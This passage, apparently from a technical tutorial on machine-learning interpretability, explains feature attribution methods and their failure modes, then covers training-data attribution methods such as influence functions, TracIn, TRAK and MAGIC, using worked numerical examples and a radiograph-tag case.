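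The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may not be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they analyze a very simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. They prove that, for suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at $x=1$ between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change and whether they identified the features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

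SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, though not reliably. On the three image datasets, every method was close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence about heat maps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at patches of pixels when they read a heat map.

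The best defence of complete methods is that their score of 1 correctly describes the whole change from baseline to input. Both $f$ and $g$ rise by 1 between the two, and the theorem doesn't apply to questions about that whole change. Integrated Gradients remains a consistent way to divide the difference between a radiograph's score and the score of a chosen reference image. For very small changes the gradient is the right tool, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, it always separates features that matter from features that don't. The engineer's question is about removing a tag, which changes the image more than a tiny step does but less than replacing it with a black image.

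Their own proposal is to fix the question first and then answer it by running the model. Take a model whose output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, and suppose we want to know whether some change of up to $\delta$ in one feature moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Testing $n$ random values in that range never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

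$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that may all vary at once, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to get above 90%, so a blind search over a whole radiograph is infeasible. An engineer who already suspects the tag can erase it and run the network once more. The theorems leave open whether trained networks have some regularity that would make methods requiring less computation reliable, and nobody has yet identified one that comes with a guarantee.

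### Features that matter but carry no information

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems are about what the model would do if a feature changed. People also use heat maps to learn about the data. If the network relies on a feature, they may infer that the feature is related to the label.

Suppose the target is a signal $s$, and there are two measurements:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

If the target is $s$ and the inputs are $x_1=s+n$ and $x_2=n$, where the noise $n$ is independent of $s$, then $x_2$ on its own carries no information about the target. The best possible model is $x_1-x_2$, which removes the noise and returns $s$ exactly. When $s=1$ and $n=2$, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the scores (3, −2), so the feature that is uninformative on its own gets a score twice the size of the output.

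Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature salience* how a suppressor could arise in a photograph. A translucent watermark covers part of a dog and part of the background. It appears equally often on dogs and cats, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. But a network could use the pixels where the watermark covers only background to work out what it added to the dog, and subtract it.

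The score of −2 describes the model correctly, since setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output by exactly 2. The mistake is to infer that $x_2$ is associated with the target. An engineer who "corrects" a network for using the watermark this way takes away its means of cleaning up the image, and accuracy may drop for no benefit. The heat map shows at best what the model uses, so she can't tell from it whether the feature is a suppressor or a shortcut. She can check the data to see whether the feature alone predicts the label, which for a hospital tag means counting tags in each age class.

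### The watermark study

Clark and colleagues also tested whether heat maps respond to what a network has learned about a watermark or only to the watermark's presence. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the first, the watermark, a pale translucent logo, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of the images in each class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version.

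The networks trained on the lopsided data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC (the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture) was 92% on test images with the same lopsided watermarks, but fell to 79% when the watermarks were evenly spread. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored about 89% on every kind of test image.

Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods:

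- Integrated Gradients
- Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP
- Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation
- two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the layers by fixed rules

For each map they divided the average score of a watermark pixel by the average score of any pixel, ignoring signs:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean of }|a_i|\text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean of }|a_i|\text{ over the whole image}}$$

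The ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and often close to 2 with it, whatever the network had learned. Averages for watermarked cat pictures show the pattern:

| Watermarks in training | Integrated Gradients | LRP (αβ variant) | Deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.38 |
| Half of each class | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| None | 2.44 | 3.18 | 1.82 |

An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the same pictures. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training or had been evenly spread explained 2% or 3% of it.

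A bright watermark on a heat map of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a watermark shortcut, because networks without the shortcut produce nearly the same map. The hand radiograph experiments produced similar false alarms. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark for a network that told horses from cars. The researchers then examined the data and found that the watermark was tied to one class. Heat maps can still be used this way, to suggest possible shortcuts that researchers then check for in the data.

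Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that the maps are largely independent of the model, but their results don't quite support this. The 3% figure compares only the two groups of networks trained on images with watermarks. When the third group is included, training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation. It would explain none if the maps came from an edge detector, which gives the same map for every network. The maps did respond to the network, but not in a way that helps find shortcuts, since the watermark scored highest in networks trained without watermarks.

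Those high scores may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 90% on clean pictures and 85% on the lopsided test set, so the watermark affected their outputs. A feature can change a network's output even if it wasn't informative in training. To find out whether the maps were unfaithful, we would have to compare each one with the change in the class score when the watermark is removed. Clark and colleagues instead compared the maps with the watermark's role in the training data.

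In another of the study's tests, the networks were retrained with the colour encoding inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. They performed as well as before, and the pictures look the same to a person either way. But with the inverted encoding, Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant gave the watermark's area *lower* scores when the watermark was present, and so did Integrated Gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

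The Integrated Gradients formula explains much of this. It multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, and a baseline of zero now meant white instead of black, so the pale watermark was close to it. Deconvolution has no such factor and kept highlighting the watermark. It is fair to blame the default baseline, but the problem is still serious for anyone who uses the software's default settings, because their attribution map depends on a convention for storing colours.

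The remaining doubt is that the ratio uses absolute values, which could hide a difference between the two groups of networks. Suppose two watermark pixels have scores of +2 and +2 in one network, and +2 and −2 in another. Both pairs count equally in the ratio, but the first contributes a total of 4 to its network's output and the second contributes nothing. If a network uses the watermark as a shortcut, the pixels' scores should consistently favour "dog", whereas if it only subtracts the watermark, the scores might cancel. Signed sums could therefore separate the two groups better than the published figures do. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs to measure importance in general rather than for one class. Many practitioners also look at maps without signs, so the result applies to them as it stands.

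### Sanity checks on random networks

An older experiment shows how much the sign can matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the modest requirement that a network's heat maps should change if we destroy what it has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the maps as they went.

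Randomizing the model's weights changed the gradient maps and those of Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image from the activations and gradients of a late layer. The Guided Backpropagation maps showed almost no change, even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

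Multiplying by the input causes this. With a random gradient, the products have random signs, but their sizes still follow the bright and dark parts of the photograph. Removing the signs therefore keeps the picture but discards what responds most to the weights, so the watermark study's use of absolute values deserves suspicion. Signed maps aren't necessarily good either, because signs that changed at random would also pass this test.

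Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training images. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients still produced digit-shaped maps that an analyst could easily have mistaken for real explanations. This is partly because convolutional networks respond to edges even before training. In a network with one random filter followed by ReLUs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern changes at edges.

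For some years people cited this work as a reason to abandon Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had determined the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network's map may therefore highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should, and the two will look alike even if the attribution method is good.

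They designed tasks in which only part of each image determined the label. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for an untrained network.

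This reply disproves the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. On ordinary photographs, though, a person looking at the method's map still couldn't tell a trained network from a scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld draw the more useful lesson that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. The engineer should still run it on her own images, since it takes little work and a method that fails it there is useless to her for debugging. Passing proves little, because a map of random numbers computed from the weights would also pass.

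### Deletion tests

If judging maps by eye is unreliable, we can test them with measurements instead. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A fast fall is supposed to mean that the map highlighted what the model was using.

A photograph with patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out patches unrelated to the tumour, the network changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The errors are systematically biased towards that class. They also affect LIME and SHAP scores, which rely on masking too.

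The ROAR benchmark retrains the network on images with the high-scoring pixels already removed, so that such gaps are part of its training data. In this test, several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. But the retrained network isn't the one the user wanted explained, and it may have learned to use other pixels. A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills the gaps with something closer to real image content.

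The choice of filling for removed patches can change which method scores best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, using the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black patches, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely separated explanations from noise. With attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation without replacing it, the random ranking scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with attention masking.

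Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled form of removal, and the wider gap between real methods and noise with masking supports this view. But the evidence comes from one network with 57% accuracy, and the standard set by Madsen and colleagues would also require training the network to handle missing patches.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a cheaper repair that leaves the network alone and adjusts its class scores $z$ afterwards:

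$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP then did better at identifying features sufficient to maintain the model's prediction. A possible problem is that the fitting also uses images whose masks cover the tumour, where the prediction should change. The scores also now describe the network and the correction together, which is fine if the hospital deploys both.

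Even a perfect form of deletion would test only which features the model uses, not which ones predict the label. Deleting the suppressor $x_2$ damages the output of $x_1-x_2$, so a method that highlights it scores well on a deletion test, even though $x_2$ doesn't predict the label on its own.

Deletion is much more reliable when the deleted feature has a natural replacement. Many hand radiographs have no tag, so the engineer can cover the letters with ordinary film background and get an image that could well have appeared in the training data. She can also paste the tag onto a radiograph from another class, as the original experimenters did. These tests don't establish which of two heat map methods is better in general, but she can find out how the tag affects the network's output without knowing that.

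### When methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same features differently for the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. It looks damning, since at most one ranking can be right. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reply that most of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. They trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases from the equation

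$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4+\varepsilon$$

where $X_2$ has an average of 2. For a case with $X_2=2$, a well-fitted network gives $X_2$ a gradient of about 1, a gradient-times-input score of about 2, and an Integrated Gradients score of about 0 if the baseline is the average case. All three are correct. They are the effect of one more unit, the contribution compared with zero, and the contribution compared with the average.

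Koenen and Wright also looked at COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending on which others had reported that attribution methods disagree. The methods ranked the features differently for individual people. But across many people, the scores for a single feature rose and fell together for most methods, except the plain gradient methods. Rankings exaggerate the disagreement, because changing the baseline can move a feature from the top of the list to the bottom even if the model stays the same.

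Interactions are another cause. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the model

$$f(X)=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$$

where $X_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. A method that averages over the other features finds that $X_1$ has no effect, because $3X_1$ and $-3X_1$ cancel. A method that leaves the other features as they are finds an effect of $3X_1X_2$. If we split the data by the value of $X_2$, both methods report $3X_1$ in one half and $-3X_1$ in the other. Herbinger and colleagues built an algorithm that searches for such splits, including ones that reduce disagreement caused by correlated features.

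This is a good way to use disagreement on tabular data, where "people with $X_2=1$" is a group one can describe. For a radiograph, a split on the value of a single pixel would be meaningless. The defence as a whole also limits how users can choose between methods. If every method is right about its own quantity, a user who can't say which quantity she wants has no good reason to pick the map that looks best.

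### When equally accurate models disagree

Attributions can also disagree when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of pairs of models that predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets, the two models ranked the features substantially differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreement was concentrated between types, such as decision trees and linear models. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason according to the SHAP scores is prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

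Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery, because the defendant's explanation depends on which model someone happened to choose. But two models that assign the same label can compute different functions. A tree can represent an interaction between age and convictions that a linear model can't, so an explanation method that gave both models identical scores would hide a real difference.

If two features are exact copies of each other in the data, one model can use only the first and another only the second. The two models make identical predictions on every case, but a faithful method has to give them opposite rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are collinear, meaning that some are close to linear functions of others, no complete ranking can be both faithful to its model and stable. The paper includes a formal version of the result in the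 proof assistant Lean. It presents the result as a limit on explaining a single model, and acknowledges that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model.

The engineer has to approve one particular network and wants to know what it does, so it isn't a problem for her that another network would have produced a different map. The defendant is also entitled to an explanation of the model that was actually used. But the same scores can mislead a researcher who reads them as a finding about why people reoffend, or which bones reveal a child's age. To support that finding, she would need to know whether the ranking holds across many models that fit the data equally well. When two features nearly duplicate each other, the data may not be enough to rank them.

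## How does training-point ranking work?

A heat map might lead the engineer to the letters "MGH", but it can't show her which training images caused the network to use them. Training-point ranking is a way to look for those images among the 12,282 radiographs in the training set. The quantity it estimates is easy to define but hard to compute.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Remove one training example $z$, train the network again, and see how much the loss on the test image changes:

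$$\mathrm{LOO}(z)=L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters learned without $z$. A positive score means the loss is higher without $z$, so training on $z$ helped.

Retraining this way needs no theory and works for any model, but if each run takes an hour, the 12,282 runs for the radiographs would take about 17 months. The engineer could then reuse the retrained networks for other test images.

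Randomness adds to the computation needed. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. The effect of removing one radiograph can be smaller than the difference between those networks. The engineer could repeat each run with different random choices and average the results, or she could fix the choices so that only the data change. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that the average predicts how a newly trained network would behave without the example, whereas fixing the random choices shows how this particular network would have turned out. Most methods address the first question, although the engineer's is closer to the second.

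### Deriving the influence function

An influence function replaces the removal of an example with a gradual change in its weight. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss over all $n$ examples. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise the result:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big] $$

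With $\epsilon=-1/n$, the extra term cancels the example's own term in the average, which is equivalent to removing the example. Koh and Liang estimate the effect using a standard derivation from statistics.

Start with the parameters. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Before the change in weight, the parameters were at $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R$ was zero. If they move by a small amount $\Delta$, the gradient of $R$ becomes about $H\Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how the training loss curves around $\hat\theta$. Ignoring terms of order $\epsilon^2$, we get

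$$H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the shift from removing the example. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss then gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

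The gradient on the right is the training example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is large in directions where the loss is flat, because moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on the other examples. The gradient on the left converts the parameter change into a change in test loss.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, which is one reason the rankings can mislead.

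### Four numbers by hand

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$. If the loss on a data point $z$ is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the total training loss is the mean, 4. The loss on a test example of 2 is then $\tfrac12(2-4)^2=2$.

The gradient of the loss for an example $z$ is $\theta-z$ and the second derivative is 1, so $H=1$. Removing $z$ should therefore shift the estimate by $(4-z)/4$. For $z=10$, the predicted shift is −1.5. The mean of the remaining points, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the true shift is −2.

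The gradient of the test loss is $4-2=2$. Multiplying each shift by 2 gives the predicted changes in test loss:

| Example removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

The predicted changes in test loss are in the right order but have the wrong sizes, for two reasons. First, the shift should be $(4-z)/3$ because only three examples remain. Second, the prediction treats the test loss as a straight line, but its slope falls from 2 at the old estimate to 0 as the estimate approaches 2. With the correct shift of −2, a constant slope would predict a change of −4, so the two errors partly cancel in the prediction of −3.

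Both errors shrink as the dataset grows, because each example then moves the estimate less. For a mean of 12,282 numbers, the predicted shift is off by less than 0.01%. The errors grow again if the engineer estimates the effect of removing a large group of examples, such as all the tagged radiographs.

The most helpful training example is 1, even though 2 is identical to the test example, because the estimate is too high and 1 pulls it down harder. Influence is therefore different from similarity. Koh and Liang found the same in an image network that distinguished dogs from fish, where some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

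They also showed how a ranking can expose a problem in the data. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. Beforehand, they removed most of the children from the training set so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. When they ranked the training patients by their influence on one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

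### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 25 million parameters has 625 trillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would require 2.5 petabytes, and inverting it would take far longer than storing it.

Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. An algorithm from the 1990s computes the product of the Hessian and any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. With such products, an iterative solver can find

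$$s_{\text{test}}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

The engineer needs to compute $s_{\text{test}}$ only once for her test radiograph. Each training image's score is then the dot product of $s_{\text{test}}$ with that image's gradient, divided by $n$.

If the loss curves downward in some direction, the inverse Hessian gives a shift with the wrong sign. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With damping, Koh and Liang obtained a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small digit classifier. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

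Language models need a cheaper approximation. A common one gives each layer its own curvature matrix and ignores the interactions between layers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the resulting score, up to a constant, as a sum over layers $\ell$:

$$\sum_\ell\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H_\ell^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(z)$$

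K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes each $H_\ell$ manageable. At each token, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the backward signal $g$ at its output. K-FAC treats the two as independent and builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices:

$$H_\ell\approx A\otimes G,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$$

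The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $G$. The inverse of $A\otimes G$ is $A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have 34 million.

EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects part of the error from the independence assumption. Both methods actually approximate the Fisher information matrix, which is related to the Hessian but never has negative curvature. An older alternative, Arnoldi iteration, keeps only the Hessian's dominant directions. In a test on a small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and took about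 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The simplest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian. GradDot scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the test example's gradient. GradCos also divides by the lengths of the two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that without this division, outliers with very large gradients score too high.

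Dividing by the curvature doesn't change the ranking in the four-number example, because the Hessian there is a single number. With two parameters, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 0) has a GradDot score of 1, and one with gradient (0, 0.5) has a score of 0.5. Dividing each score by the curvature in its direction gives 0.1 and 5. The second example now ranks higher because little else in the training data constrains the parameter it affects.

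Koh and Liang saw the effect when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7 when they left out the Hessian, but many of the 7s turned out to be harmful when they included it.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, defined influence by what happened during training instead of by what would happen without an example. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the test loss fell at each step that used the example:

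$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

If training uses one example per step, the examples' scores add up to the total fall in test loss. This is the same kind of completeness as in Integrated Gradients, and the two methods share an author, Mukund Sundararajan.

In practice, TracIn estimates the change in test loss at each step instead of measuring it. A step of gradient descent on a training example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so the test loss falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn is therefore roughly a sum of GradDot scores over training. The practical version computes these scores only at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation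 of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes per step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did, because the gradients become small once the loss levels off.

The four numbers show how far a TracIn score can be from the effect of removal. Start with an estimate of 0, take the examples in the order 10, 1, 2, 3, and move the estimate halfway towards each:

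| Step | Estimate after the step | Test loss after the step | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | – |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.125 | +0.375 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.281 | −0.156 |

The step on 10 raised the test loss by 2.5. But if we skip that step, the run ends at 2.125 instead of 2.75, and the final test loss is only 0.27 lower, because the later steps reversed most of that increase. The scores also depend on the order of the training points. In the order 1, 2, 3, 10, the score for 10 is −8.24 and the score for 3 becomes positive. The checkpoint version ignores the order, which Pruthi and colleagues see as an advantage.

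One argument for TracIn's definition over leave-one-out is that when the data contain near copies, removing one copy has almost no effect, even if the copies together were important. This weakness of leave-one-out matters for the engineer, because when she removes one tagged radiograph, thousands of others with the same tag remain in the training data.

The TracIn paper's main evidence comes from a search for wrong labels. In the test, 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were deliberately mislabelled. TracIn and an influence function, both using only the network's last layer, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its list, while the influence function placed fewer than half there. This is good evidence for using TracIn to clean data, but a method can find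 wrong labels without predicting how removing a training image would affect the model.

### Training on many subsets

Data Shapley deals with copies by computing a Shapley value for each training example, with the model's performance as the payoff. Two copies share the credit, because whichever is added to the training set first changes the performance. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact calculation requires training on each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ examples, which means 16 runs for the four numbers and a 3,698-digit number of runs for the radiographs.

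Datamodels need fewer runs. They are the counterpart of LIME for training data: train on many random subsets, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were present. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the fit as

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\beta^\top\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The vector $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each example in subset $S_j$ and a 0 for every other example, and $f(S_j)$ is the output after training on that subset. The coefficients $\beta$ are the scores, and the penalty sets many of them to zero. An accurate fit can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

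### The linear datamodeling score

The same idea provides a test for any ranking. If the scores $\tau_i$ measure influence, adding them up should predict the output of a model trained on a subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs on $m$ random subsets:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

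A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and random attributions score about 0. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate the score, so researchers can use it in settings where datamodels would require too much compute.

With four numbers there are six subsets of size two. The table gives the true test loss after training on each pair, the loss that the influence function predicts, and the loss that a datamodel predicts after an unpenalised fit to the same six results:

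| Examples kept | True test loss | Influence function | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | −0.5 | −0.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 and 10 | 6.125 | 3.5 | 7.08 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 4 | 8.08 |
| 3 and 10 | 10.125 | 4.5 | 9.08 |

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, and both columns rank the pairs identically, so both have an LDS of about 0.90. Yet the influence function predicts less than half of the largest loss, and both methods predict a negative loss for the first pair, which is impossible.

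The LDS also averages over random subsets. A random half of the radiographs contains about half of the tagged ones, and a network trained on it can still learn the shortcut. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if every tagged image were missing, which is the case the engineer cares about most.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approximate datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. It replaces the network with a simpler model for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists:

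1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. Each example's gradient then acts as its list of features, and the problem becomes logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of entries to a few thousand or fewer. Dot products between gradients stay nearly the same.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
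4. Repeat with several networks trained on random subsets, and average.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

With $\phi$ for a shortened gradient and $\Phi$ for the matrix of all the training examples' shortened gradients, the third step gives

$$\tau=\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

The small matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. $Q$ multiplies each training example's score by one minus the probability the network assigns to its correct label, so examples the network has learned well score low.

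On image classifiers and a BERT text classifier, TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) checked each approximation separately and found that the linear one preserved most of the ranking. But randomly shortening the gradients to 450 entries instead of 1,350 reduced the share of cases in which TRAK identified the correct top training example from 68% to 26%. An engineer who looks only at the first few radiographs on the list is therefore better off with longer gradients.

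### Differentiating through the training run

A trained network's parameters result from a series of updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples it used. Unrolled differentiation applies the chain rule to the whole series to compute how the test loss responds to each example's weight. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and unlike TracIn, it follows each example's effect through all the later steps. In the run that began with 10, it gives the exact effect of skipping that step on the final estimate, −0.625.

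SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), makes this more efficient by dividing training into a few segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE treats the curvature and gradients as statistically constant within each segment, so it can work from a few checkpoints instead of every update.

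MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example's weight, without this approximation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices in training and work backward through the actual run, reloading the parameters and examples of each step. They tested the method by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, where the best earlier method reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than chance.

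Part of that gap arises because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate an average over random training choices, while the test fixes one set of choices. But the engineer also has one fixed network, so the test suits her purpose. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data are removed, because even an exact derivative describes only small changes.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative change abruptly. Many standard training procedures fail this condition, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Developers can often find a smooth variant, but they have to do so before training the network, so it would probably be too late for the hospital's engineer.

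The other obstacle is that each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. For a single test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes and was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. For thousands of images, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster because their running time hardly grows with the number of images.

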